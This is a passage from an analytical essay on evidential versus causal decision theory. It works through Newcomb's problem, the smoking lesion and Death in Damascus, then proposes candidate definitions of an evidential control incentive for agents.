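The first two premises imply that P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C). Independence works in both directions, so P(C | A, T) = P(C | not A, T). If the act is linked to some state S only through C, then P(S | A, T) = P(S | T). The agent already knows T, so its act is no evidence about S. In the graph, T is the act's only parent and the agent observes it, so the condition for the agreement proof is met.

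Suppose the lesion causes a craving in 90% of those who have it, and 10% of other people have the craving too. The craving makes people more likely to smoke, but some resist it. An agent that notices the craving puts the probability of the lesion at 0.9 whether or not it smokes. Smoking is then worth 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining −90. Without the craving, smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −10. The evidential agent smokes in both cases, because once it knows whether it has the craving, smoking doesn't change the probability that it has the lesion.

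David Lewis accepted that the defence works for fully rational agents, but pointed out that other agents also have to make decisions. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence them, or they may not know how strong their desires are. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that a fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories, each used by an agent capable of following it. This is a reasonable way to compare ideals of rationality, but it is less helpful for predicting the incentives of an actual evidential agent, which may know little about its own motives.

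Paul Horwich objected that even an agent who knows her beliefs and desires may not know how they produce her choice. If she doubts that she maximises expected utility, her choice may still give her evidence about the prediction. The second premise also fails if the predictor has examined the agent's decision rule, since two agents with the same beliefs and desires can follow different rules. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* describes a predictor who considers both the agent's inclination and whether she will follow through with it. Her choice can then be informative even if she already knows her inclination.

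### Learning one's motives by deliberating

The third premise raises the question of when the agent learns its motives. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent gradually becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act currently looks better. As it approaches certainty, it learns more about its own motives, and the correlation between its act and the prediction weakens.

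In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent prefers one box only while its choice shifts the probability of the million by more than 0.001. An undecided agent sees a strong correlation and leans towards one box. The correlation then weakens until the shift is exactly 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. In Skyrms's model, deliberation stops there, with the agent nearly but not completely sure that it will take one box.

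Huttegger changes the model so that the agent keeps learning about its motives even when the two acts are tied. The correlation keeps fading, and the agent moves back towards taking both boxes until it is certain to do so. He acknowledges that this may not happen if the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent can discover by deliberating.

Khan shows that the change doesn't solve a problem called Death in Damascus. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow, and that he has already predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10, and the journey subtracts 1.

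| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death's predictions are 99% accurate, an evidential agent that hasn't deliberated about its motives values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9, so it stays. The causal agent can't settle on either act. The more it expects to stay, the more likely it thinks Death is to come to Damascus, and the better fleeing looks. The two acts have equal value when the probability that Death goes to Aleppo is 0.45, so a causal agent that keeps revising its beliefs ends up undecided, leaning slightly towards staying.

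If deliberation removes the correlation for the evidential agent, it will prefer to stay when its final probability for Aleppo is above 0.45 and to flee when it is below. Khan finds that the result depends on how the correlation fades, so the two agents need not reach the same conclusion. How it fades makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because once the correlation has gone, taking two boxes is better at any probability.

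### Ratifiable decisions

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, also wanted it to recommend taking both boxes. He proposed that agents should make ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act is still best given the probabilities the agent would have after deciding on it.

If the predictor is 99% accurate, deciding on one box raises the agent's probability for the million to 0.99, and deciding on both lowers it to 0.01. The agent then compares the two acts while holding this probability fixed.

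| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding on one | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| After deciding on both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both is better in each row, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable. The calculation assumes that carrying out a decision adds no evidence beyond what the decision itself supplied. This assumption is false if the predictor can also foresee when the agent will fail to do what it decided.

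In Death in Damascus, neither decision is ratifiable. An agent that has decided to stay would value fleeing at 8.9 and staying at 0.1, while one that has decided to flee would value staying at 9.9 and fleeing at −0.9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability doesn't make the two theories agree in every case. Joyce argued that the reason for requiring ratifiability already relies on causal ideas.

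### Treating an act as an intervention

Glymour and Meek make the two agents agree by a different method, which Stern reconstructs. Let I be a variable that has no causes in the graph and can set the act to any value. The act is a collider on the path I → act ← hidden cause, so it blocks the path. An agent that conditions on I therefore gets the causal answer from the evidential formula. As Stern (2019) points out in *Decision and Intervention*, Glymour and Meek take no position on whether agents should see their acts as interventions.

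Schwarz doubts that a suitable intervention always exists. If an agent's dispositions fully determine its choice, there is no independent variable to serve as I, yet the agent still has a decision to make. Random electrical fluctuations in its muscles might sometimes serve as I, but the agent doesn't control them, so they are a poor model of choosing.

His third objection, which he credits to Stern, also reveals an assumption in the agreement proof. Suppose an agent is equally unsure between two hypotheses about the probabilities in its graph. Under the first, the probability that it chooses a certain act is 0.9, and so is the probability of a good outcome. Under the second, both are 0.1. Each hypothesis treats the act and the outcome as independent. But choosing the act raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of the good outcome becomes

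0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the agent doesn't choose the act, the same calculation gives 0.18. The proof assumed R was known, but an agent that is unsure of R and thinks its behaviour is linked to the answer can treat its act as evidence even though the graph contains no hidden cause.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern proposes that a choice is genuine only if the objective chances just beforehand don't favour any option. Both hypotheses would then have to give the act a probability of 0.5, so choosing it would support neither hypothesis. Stern argues that this view would rescue Glymour and Meek's idea, but leaves open whether the view is true.

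He also describes a case where the agent already knows an effect of its act. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies are more likely to survive if the cause is smoking than if it is a genetic condition. Smoking would be good news, even as an intervention, because the baby's weight is a collider between smoking and the condition. Influence diagrams, which have no loops, exclude such cases.

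### Spohn's reflexive graphs

Spohn accepts causal decision theory but thinks it recommends taking one box. He adds a node for the decision, by which he means the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. The act is a separate node that the decision causes. Spohn calls the result a reflexive decision graph because it includes the agent's own state of mind.

In Eells's account of Newcomb's problem, some hidden factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act:

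prediction ← hidden factor → decision → act

The agent knows its decision, so the act is no evidence about the prediction and it should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the decision itself may be the common cause:

prediction ← decision → act

Deciding on one box then causes the million to be there, and even a causal agent should make that decision.

He defends this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you have no reason to drink. But if you decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the money is worth more to you than avoiding the illness.

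Spohn removes the decision node and draws an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow stands for the common cause he removed, and doesn't mean that the act changes the past. In this graph, the causal and evidential rules both recommend taking one box. The new arrow also creates a directed path act → prediction → money, so the existing graphical test would allow an instrumental control incentive on the prediction.

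This doesn't help with the lesion, because the decision doesn't cause the lesion. Spohn would advise someone with the lesion to smoke, and would advise against it only if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer.

Even in Newcomb's problem, Spohn's solution requires the agent to have been committed to one box before the prediction, although most people would first hear about the boxes when they were standing in front of them. He admits this may be a weakness, but replies that people can be committed to something they have never considered, just as they believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. If the agent decides only after the prediction, its decision can't have caused the prediction, and Spohn's argument no longer applies.

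### Where the two agents still differ

A chess program that sees the whole board usually fits the ordinary diagram, because its opponent knows nothing about it except its moves and no hidden factor influences both its choice of move and the outcome. Such a program would play the same way under either rule.

The two kinds of agent can disagree in many human situations. Everitt, Leike and Hutter mention employers who predict whether their employees are trustworthy, and people who predict whether their partners will be faithful. If the stakes are high enough, these predictions don't need to be very accurate for the agents to disagree. For example, an employee tempted to take something small from the office may not know what her employer has noticed about her character. If she reasons evidentially, she treats taking it as evidence that her employer already distrusts her. If she knew exactly which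 traits the employer had noticed, and that the employer had no other evidence, taking it would no longer be evidence of the employer's opinion.

Statistics about other people can also make the two kinds of agent appear to disagree. MacDermott and colleagues note that an evidential agent can estimate the value of an act by watching similar agents in the same situation. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, but their records don't mention how the patients looked. In the records, receiving the drug is then a sign of severe illness. A program that chooses treatments from the records alone might treat its own decision to prescribe the drug as the same sign. But it never sees the patients, so their appearance can influence its choice only through what the records contain. If the program accounts for this, the agreement proof applies to it, and it should evaluate the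 drug as a causal agent would.

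## What an incentive over something one cannot cause could mean

One could say that the evidential agent in the lesion example has an incentive to control the lesion, but that could mean three different things:

- The agent prefers acts that are good news about the lesion.
- The agent chooses as if it controlled the lesion.
- The agent's act changes whether it has the lesion.

An instrumental control incentive requires real influence, and smoking has no influence on the lesion. An incentive concept that fits the evidential agent must therefore be based on the news its act provides or on the control it appears to have.

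### News, apparent control and influence

Abstaining is better news about the lesion than smoking by 80 units, and the evidential agent abstains for that reason.

The evidential agent also chooses as if it controlled the lesion. A causal agent that falsely believes smoking causes the lesion, with probability 0.9 for smokers and 0.1 for abstainers, values smoking at 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining at −10, just as the evidential agent does. The same construction works for any upstream variable X if the agent observes nothing and the act is linked to utility only through its effects and through X. If we add an arrow from the act to X and give X the probabilities P(x | d), a causal agent that believes the new graph ranks the acts as an evidential agent does with the old one.

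Smoking still does not affect whether someone has the lesion. If experimenters tossed a coin to decide who smokes, half the smokers and half the abstainers would have it.

The two agents stop behaving alike when the decision changes. Suppose each must decide whether to ban cigarettes in a town whose residents fit the statistics. The agent with the false belief expects the ban to cut the share of people with the lesion from 50% to 10%, which is worth 40 units per resident. The evidential agent knows the true graph and that a ban is not evidence about anyone's genes. It therefore expects the share to stay at 50% and the ban only to deprive residents of the pleasure of smoking. Someone who had only watched this agent refuse cigarettes might have expected it to support the ban.

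A causal agent can also agree that smoking is bad news. If it trusts the statistics and a reliable friend predicts that it will smoke, it should raise its probability of having the lesion to 0.9. It smokes anyway, because not smoking would not change whether it has the lesion. The two agents can therefore agree completely about what each act reveals but differ over whether this is a reason to act.

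### Managing the news

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gibbard and Harper's distinction as one between auspicious and efficacious acts. Abstaining is auspicious because it is good news, and smoking is efficacious because it gets the agent something it wants.

In 1981 Lewis objected that the evidential rule recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about things the agent can't control. On his view, an agent that abstains to avoid a bad sign gives up 10 units and gains nothing in return.

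Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* takes the causal side but allows some such news to count. It distinguishes news that the world is good from news that the act can improve it, and holds that only the second kind should count in the act's favour. In the lesion example, smoking adds 10 units with or without the lesion, so learning about the lesion doesn't change how much good the agent should expect smoking to do. In Death in Damascus, deciding to stay is evidence that Death is coming to Damascus, and therefore that staying will do less good than fleeing.

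Some evidentialists have answered Lewis by trying to change the verdict. Richard Jeffrey required decisions to be ratifiable, and Eells offered the tickle defence. Huw Price instead questions the contrast behind Lewis's accusation. As Vassend (2022) notes in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Price holds that causal probability is just a kind of evidential probability. If Price is right, Lewis can't treat control as a separate fact that the evidential agent has overlooked.

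Arif Ahmed argues that the causal rule is the one that goes wrong. In his example *Betting on the Past*, an agent in a deterministic world must take one of two bets, both on whether the past determined that the agent would take Bet 2.

| | The past leads to Bet 2 | The past does not lead to Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Take Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whatever the past was like, so the causal agent takes it. But taking Bet 1 guarantees that the past did not lead the agent to take Bet 2, and so the agent loses $1. Taking Bet 2 guarantees a win of $1, so the agent can come out ahead only by managing the news. The agent knows all this beforehand, which makes the causal choice hard to defend.

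### Control without causation

Some people who accept such verdicts go further and say that the agent controls things it can't cause. Their strongest example is a stricter version of the prisoner's dilemma between agents with the same source code. Two copies of a deterministic program run in separate rooms with identical inputs, and no signal can pass between them. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

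Suppose the program starts out 99% sure that its copy will take the $1,000. By the causal rule, sending is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and taking is worth $11,000, so the program takes the money. But the copies can't choose differently, so a program that sends is certain to receive $1,000,000, not the $10,000 expected under the causal rule.

The argument for the word "control" is that the link holds however the program tests it. If each room has a whiteboard, the program can put any sentence it likes on its copy's board by writing that sentence on its own board. The boards will match even if the program invents the sentence on the spot or tries as hard as it can to make them differ.

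The fact that the copy's behaviour is already settled isn't enough to rule out the program's control over it. In a deterministic world the program's own future is settled too, and most people would still say that somebody in such a world controls what they have for lunch. The claim is only that what was always going to happen depends, in the sense that matters for choosing, on what the program decides, not that the program changes the past.

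This is persuasive for exact copies and much weaker for the lesion. Copies act alike whatever their reasons, but the smoking statistics may not apply to an agent that abstains to get evidence that it lacks the lesion. Unlike a causal arrow, control between copies also runs equally in both directions. It is therefore safer to say that the agent chooses as if it had control, which covers both cases and leaves open how robust the link is.

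### When the best act is to do nothing

Vassend argues that the evidential rule has trouble even in ordinary cases with no hidden cause of the act. His example is a computer that occasionally freezes. The owner knows nothing about computers and has no repair shop nearby, so it seems best to leave the machine alone. The reasoning has two premises:

1. Leaving the computer alone does not affect the probability that it works.
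2. Tinkering with it lowers that probability.

He models such systems with a hidden state U that takes two values with roughly equal probability. U influences a component X, which usually matches it, and the system works exactly when they match. If X matches U 90% of the time, the system works with probability 0.9 when left alone. If the owner forces X to either value, X matches U only half the time, so the probability falls to 0.5. The causal agent can accept both premises, because leaving the system alone doesn't change the graph or any of its probabilities.

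For the evidential agent, Vassend translates both premises into comparisons with the unconditional probability that the system works. He then argues that they contradict each other. The unconditional probability is an average over everything the agent might do, so it can't equal the probability given one act and exceed the probability given all the others. If the owner thinks there is a 20% chance of tinkering, it is

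0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

Leaving the computer alone then raises the probability to 0.9, which contradicts the first premise. Conditioning on a common cause can't help, because there is none.

The proof has a gap because one step multiplies a strict inequality by the probability of each act, which makes both sides equal if that probability is zero. For an owner who is certain not to tinker, the unconditional probability is 0.9 and both premises are true. Vassend allows conditional probabilities for acts of probability zero, so his assumptions don't exclude this owner. He must also assume that the agent gives tinkering a nonzero probability.

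Even with that assumption, the evidential agent makes the right choice, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend accepts that an evidentialist could drop the first premise, but thinks doing so has a serious drawback. If the computer has frozen about once every three weeks, it seems natural to give it a 2/3 chance of getting through next week. The evidential agent can't rely on that frequency alone, because it also has to factor in the probability that it will tinker.

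This is a minor drawback. The record comes from weeks when nobody tinkered, so it supports a probability of 2/3 *given* no tinkering, and an owner who might tinker should expect worse. The agent needs only one probability distribution, covering the system together with the agent's acts, because it can recover the distribution for the system by itself by conditioning on leaving the system alone. Vassend objects to a similar proposal that the agent would need both distributions, and he sees no evidential reason to keep both.

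The example does affect how one should measure news. Measured against the unconditional probability, the news that the agent leaves the computer alone is good by 0.08 if the chance of tinkering is 20%, and by 0.2 if it is 50%. The difference between leaving it alone and tinkering is 0.4 in both cases, so a measure that compares the acts with each other doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks each one is.

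### The value of revelation

Decision analysts, who advise people on complicated choices, already have a measure of how good a piece of news would be. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, credit the idea to Ronald Howard and compare it with the value of control and with a simpler measure of intervention, the value of do:

- The **value of do** is the most one should pay to set a variable to its best value.
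- The **value of revelation** is how much better off one would be after learning that the variable has its best value.

Income tax illustrates the difference between choosing an outcome and learning that it will happen. Your income affects both how much tax you pay and how much money you have left. Choosing to pay no tax would leave you with more money, but learning that you will pay none may be a sign that you have lost your job.

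Suppose a worker has a 90% chance of keeping a job that pays $100,000, with $20,000 in tax, and otherwise earns nothing and pays no tax. Expected income after tax is 0.9 × $80,000 = $72,000. Setting the tax to zero raises this to $90,000, so the value of do is $18,000. The value of control is the same, because zero tax is best whether or not the worker keeps the job. But learning that the tax will be zero lowers expected income to zero, because it means the worker has lost the job. The best news is that the tax will be $20,000, which raises expected income after tax to $80,000, so the value of revelation is $8,000.

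The measures differ in another way for a sales forecast. Forcing the forecast to predict high demand is useless to a shop, because the prediction then gives no information about demand. Making the forecast more accurate is useful, and seeing an unforced forecast of high demand is good news.

Shachter and Heckerman prove that all three values are equal if the variable has no parents in the graph, or if it d-separates its parents from the things the agent values. When exposure to a disease affects health only through infection, for example, learning that one isn't infected is worth exactly as much as preventing the infection.

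The lesion has no parents, so the measures agree about it. The causal agent expects −40 before learning anything and 10 after learning that it has no lesion, an improvement of 50. But the value of revelation can't be the missing incentive, because in the version of Newcomb's problem with an extra $500 for heads, learning that the coin landed heads is worth $250, even though the coin gives the agent no reason to prefer one act over the other.

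The value of revelation measures what the news would be worth if it arrived directly, but not how much of that news the act carries. Multiplying what is at stake by how much the act shifts the probability includes both. The result is 0 for the coin, because taking one box doesn't shift the probability of heads, and 80 for the lesion. This calculation separates the two cases correctly, but it needs refinement for variables that have more than two values or whose importance depends on the act.

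### Pleasure in good signs

Psychologists and economists have studied people who seem to choose acts for the evidence those acts provide. *Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) starts with a dieter who turns down a plate of cookies. One plate has no visible effect on the dieter's waistline, but refusing it may be evidence of willpower.

In their model, a person has a disposition θ, such as generosity or a weakness for alcohol, and doesn't know exactly what it is. The person's self-image is a probability distribution f(θ). V(θ) is how good it would feel to find out for certain that the disposition is θ. Choosing x changes the self-image to f(θ | x), and the person maximises

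u(x, θ) + λ × Σ V(θ) [f(θ | x) − f(θ)].

The term u(x, θ) is outcome utility, which comes from what the act brings about. The rest is diagnostic utility, the gain or loss in self-esteem, weighted by λ. The prior f(θ) is the same for every act, so it doesn't affect which act is best. *A Response to Prelec* discusses cases where the two kinds of utility conflict, such as a former smoker considering a single cigarette, which has positive outcome utility and negative diagnostic utility.

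Prelec and Bodner argue that a disposition can influence a person's choice even when the conscious mind doesn't know it, because the "gut" does. They also assume that people recognize their own motives when they interpret their acts. Someone who gives 25 cents to charity can't take it as proof of altruism, because a selfish person would pay that much just to feel altruistic. Wanting an act to be evidence of a good disposition therefore makes it weaker evidence.

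Diagnostic utility resembles the evidential rule, but a causal agent can have it too, because a change in self-image is an effect of the act. Suppose the causal agent in the lesion example also worries, and the worry lowers its utility by 15 times the probability it assigns to the lesion after acting. If it trusts the statistics, smoking is now worth −40 − 13.5 = −53.5 and abstaining −50 − 1.5 = −51.5, so it abstains. The graph has a directed path from smoking through the agent's belief to its worry, so the agent has an ordinary instrumental control incentive on the belief, but still none on the lesion.

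The two agents would act differently if they knew that they would immediately forget whether they had smoked. The causal agent would smoke, because its worry would no longer depend on the act. The evidential agent would still abstain, because it cares about the lesion and not about how it will feel.

### The cold-water experiment

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes without causing them. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then repeat the cold-water test. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought the study was about the psychology and medicine of athletics.

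Between the two tests, the students heard a made-up lecture about an inborn heart condition that shortens life. As Prelec and Bodner describe it, half of them were told that people with the condition tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half were told the opposite. After about a minute of vigorous exercise, the large majority changed their tolerance in the direction they had been told was a sign of a healthy heart. Most were not aware that they had tried to influence the result.

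Because the two groups heard opposite stories, a general effect of exercise on tolerance can't explain why their tolerance changed in opposite directions. But the experiment can't show whether the students were evidential agents, because they may have wanted the relief of a good result, which a causal agent can also want.

A second experiment in the same paper asked 315 undergraduates about an imaginary election. Some read a theory on which their own vote would be a sign that like-minded people would also vote, and others read a theory on which it would not. The causal effect of one vote was the same under both theories, but more students said they would vote under the first. Prelec and Bodner call this "magical" self-signalling, after the feeling that one's own vote makes others vote. This experiment is closer to the twin programs than the cold water experiment is, although the students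 only stated what they would do.

Later experiments in *Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014) found a similar pattern. Women were told that their pain tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. They changed their tolerance in the favourable direction, but the effort they reported changed in the opposite direction. The same happened when people searched for hidden pictures and believed that their performance revealed their self-control.

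Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people divide their belief between two explanations of their behaviour, free choice and factors outside their control. People can then change their behaviour while crediting the result to those factors. This doesn't require them to lie to themselves as one person lies to another. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) criticises the view that self-deception works like deceiving someone else, and names Quattrone and Tversky among the researchers guided by that view.

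*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) found the limit in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. Participants were asked to go as quickly as they could and told that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. They adjusted their speed to get the flattering sign only when the feedback on their performance was vague. Sloman and colleagues explain this with the distinction between observing and intervening. Vague feedback lets people treat their speed as something they merely observe, while exact figures make it harder to overlook that they chose it. The evidential agent of decision theory doesn't need this vagueness, because it can know exactly why it is abstaining and still count its abstinence as good news.

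## Candidate definitions of an evidential control incentive

A useful measure multiplies what is at stake in a variable by how far the act shifts the variable's probability. It does not yet define an evidential control incentive, and no paper from 2023 to 2026 appears to offer a definition.

Papers on incentives from those years still require the decision to cause the variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* distinguishes the instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over the variable, from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Both require a directed path from the decision to the variable. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training agents to optimise one step at a time, applies the graphical test from *Agent Incentives* unchanged. It proves that such an agent has a control incentive on the state and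 rewards that directly follow its act, but not on later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) broadens the definition, but only to include causal influence that would otherwise count as an accidental side effect.

The four candidates below are therefore new proposals, not published results. Some borrow tools from research on causation that was not about incentives.

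### Three tests for a definition

A good definition should pass three tests:

1. The reduction test: if no hidden cause influences the act and nothing else depends on the agent's decision rule, the definition agrees with the instrumental control incentive.
2. The evidence test: an upstream variable has no incentive if the act is no evidence about it.
3. The marker test: a variable that affects utility can have an incentive, but a variable that is merely a sign of it cannot.

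The evidence test covers only upstream variables because it would otherwise conflict with the reduction test. Suppose an agent sends the message "yes" or "no" through a machine that tosses a fair coin and reverses the message if the coin lands heads. The recipient sees the coin and undoes any reversal. The agent gains 1 if the recipient reads "yes". Whatever the agent sends, the transmitted text is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so the act provides no evidence about the text. But the agent influences the recipient only through that text, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the text.

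To illustrate the marker test, let T be the result of a blood test for the lesion. The result is correct 90% of the time and has no effect on anyone's health, and the agent doesn't know it when deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is evidence of a positive result, but only because it is evidence of the lesion. The instrumental control incentive already excludes such markers when they are effects of an act. For example, when Mr Jones waters his lawn, he changes the reading on a moisture meter, but the reading doesn't affect the grass, so he has no incentive to control it.

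### Substituting conditional probabilities

The instrumental control incentive depends on what utility would be if the agent kept its act d but X took the value it would have had under another act d'. The simplest evidential version replaces that value with what one would expect X to be on learning that the agent had chosen d'. X then has an incentive if, for every act d that is best by the evidential rule, some alternative d' gives

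Σₓ E[U | x, d, pa_D] × [P(x | d', pa_D) − P(x | d, pa_D)] ≠ 0.

The first factor is the expected utility of each value of X for an agent that does d. The second is how much the probability of that value would change if the agent did d' instead.

In Newcomb's problem, let d be taking one box and d' taking both. For an agent that takes one box, the prediction is worth $1,000,000 if it was "one box" and nothing otherwise. Switching to both boxes lowers the probability of the good prediction from 0.99 to 0.01, so the result is

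1,000,000 × (0.01 − 0.99) = −980,000.

In the lesion example, let d be abstaining and d' smoking. The lesion lowers an abstainer's payoff by 100, and smoking raises the lesion's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so the result is −80. The result is 0 for the coin in the version of Newcomb's problem with a $500 bonus, and also for the prediction when both boxes are transparent. Conditional substitution passes the evidence test in general, because the second factor is 0 whenever the act is not evidence about X.

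Research on fairness gives this candidate some support. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, ask why an employer might hire people from two groups at different rates. Part of the gap may run through effects of group membership, such as where people live, and part may come from common causes of group membership and hiring. They derive a formula for each part, assuming that the graph leaves out no common causes. Both formulas have the form of conditional substitution, where X is an effect of group membership in one and a common cause in the other. The same expression can therefore measure both influence through a downstream variable and evidence about an upstream one.

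Conditional substitution fails the marker test. Smoking raises the probability of a positive blood test from 0.18 to 0.82. An abstainer with a positive result has a 50% chance of having the lesion, compared with about 1.2% after a negative result, so their expected utilities are −50 and −1.2. The result for T is

(−50 + 1.2) × (0.82 − 0.18) = −31.2,

although changing the test result would do nobody any good.

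The same weakness makes conditional substitution fail the reduction test, even when the act has no hidden causes. Suppose watering raises the probability of wet soil from 0.2 to 0.8, the grass is healthy only in wet soil, and healthy grass is worth 1. If the moisture meter is right 90% of the time, conditional substitution gives −0.32 for the meter's reading when Mr Jones considers not watering. Conditional substitution also misses the incentive on the transmitted text in the message example, because the text has the same probabilities whatever the agent sends.

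The size and sign of the result also don't show which act the agent favours. In Death in Damascus, an evidential agent stays in Damascus. If d is staying and d' is fleeing, the result for Death's destination is 10 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 9.8. This is the value of Death going to Aleppo *for someone who stays*. It shows that Death's destination matters to the agent, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to flee, because an agent that flees would meet Death in Aleppo.

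A nonzero result also does not mean that the evidence changes the agent's choice. With the weaker statistics, in which 54% of people with the lesion smoke and 46% of those without it do, conditional substitution still gives 8 for the lesion, because abstaining would be better news by that amount. But the evidential agent smokes, because the pleasure of smoking is worth 10. *Incentives from a causal perspective* mentions Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's stricter idea of asking whether the agent would act differently if its decision did not influence the variable. In an evidential version, we would ask whether the agent would act differently if its act were not evidence about the variable. It would with the original statistics, but not with the weaker ones.

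### Adding interventions

To exclude markers, we can measure what X is worth by setting it from outside:

Σₓ E[U | do(x), do(d), pa_D] × [P(x | d', pa_D) − P(x | d, pa_D)] ≠ 0.

The second factor still describes what the act reveals, but the first now describes X's causal effect. In Newcomb's problem, the result for the prediction is still −980,000, because the prediction and the choice together determine the money. The result for the lesion is still −80. But setting the blood test to positive or negative leaves an abstainer's expected utility at −50, so the result for T becomes 0. The result for the moisture meter is also 0, for the same reason.

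This mixed version still misses the transmitted text because it uses the text's probabilities separately from the coin, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely whatever the agent sends. The instrumental control incentive holds the coin toss fixed while changing the message, which shows that a different message would have produced a different text.

The mixed version also requires causal knowledge that the evidential agent never uses. Suppose T is not a test result but a protein in the blood, with the same probabilities as before. In one world the lesion produces the protein. In another the protein produces the lesion. The joint probabilities of smoking, protein, lesion and cancer can be identical in the two worlds, so an evidential agent would make the same choice in both for the same reasons. In the first world, the mixed version gives 0 for the protein. In the second, forcing the protein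 to be present gives an abstainer a 90% chance of the lesion, while forcing it to be absent gives a 10% chance, and the result is

(−90 + 10) × (0.82 − 0.18) = −51.2.

The difference would not affect a prediction of whether the agent will smoke, but it would matter to a doctor, because a drug that removed the protein would prevent cancer only in the second world.

One could reply that the agent's values ought to reflect this difference. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) argues that causal knowledge should often constrain what people value. For example, a headache pill is worth more to someone with a headache, but only if they believe the pill works. Vassend proposes that once we hold a variable's direct effects fixed, the value it adds should not depend on anything else except its causes.

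The evidential agent violates this condition. The blood test has no effects, so under the condition a positive result should have the same value whether or not the agent already knows that it has cancer. But if we ignore the pleasure of smoking, a positive result lowers the agent's expected utility from −50 to −90, whereas after a diagnosis of cancer it makes no difference. We can count this as a fault in the agent if we accept Vassend's condition, but if we want to describe the agent as it is, we must accept that the marker test applies a standard the agent doesn't follow.

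This drawback seems acceptable. An analyst who looks for instrumental control incentives already needs an accurate causal graph, and an incentive on a blood test would be a poor guide to what to change. But the result then depends on both the agent's beliefs and the causal structure of the world, so it no longer describes the agent's reasons alone.

### Splitting off the spurious effect

Another approach starts from the difference between two acts and removes the part that a causal agent would recognise. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, define the experimental spurious effect of an act as the difference between conditioning on it and intervening on it. For expected utility, this is

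E[U | d] − E[U | do(d)].

They prove that the total difference between two acts equals the causal effect plus the difference between their spurious effects. If the prior probability that the opaque box contains the million is 0.5, the total difference in Newcomb's problem divides as follows.

| | Take one box | Take both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
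| Intervening on the act | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| Spurious effect | $490,000 | −$490,000 | $980,000 |

So 979,000 = −1,000 + 980,000, whatever the prior probability. In the lesion example, the evidential agent prefers abstaining by 70, which is the sum of a causal effect of −10 and a spurious difference of 80.

A "spurious" correlation in this sense is still a real one. Plecko and Bareinboim explain that such differences arise from comparing different kinds of people, an observation they trace to Karl Pearson in the nineteenth century. Sjölander makes the related point that once we fix everything about an individual, including the noise terms, an act gives that person the same utility whether they choose it or are forced into it. The whole 80 arises because smokers and abstainers differ on average.

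If the spurious difference is 0 for every pair of acts, the evidential and causal agents rank the acts identically. The split is therefore a good first check on whether a decision needs an evidential analysis. But an incentive concerns a particular variable, so we also need to divide the spurious effect among variables.

Plecko and Bareinboim do this by updating only some of the hidden factors when they condition on an act. They keep one factor at its prior probabilities, update the rest, and attribute the resulting change to that factor, then do the same with the next. In data on risk predictions used by courts in Broward County, Florida, they found a spurious effect of −2.6 percentage points for white defendants. Age accounted for about 85% of it and sex for the rest.

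This method gives the right answer in the lesion case. It attributes the whole spurious difference to the lesion and none to the blood test, because the test doesn't influence smoking. In Newcomb's problem, however, it attributes the difference to the agent's predisposition and none to the prediction, because the prediction doesn't cause the choice. A definition based on this method would therefore exclude the prediction, which is the variable that makes Newcomb's problem interesting.

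The division can also depend on the order of the factors. Suppose cancer requires two genes, A and B, and each occurs independently in half the population. Of the people with both genes, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. The probability of having both is then 0.75 among smokers and 0.25 in the whole population. If cancer lowers utility by 100, the spurious effect of smoking is −50. Holding back gene A first attributes −30 to gene A and −20 to gene B. Starting with gene B reverses the figures, although the two genes play identical roles.

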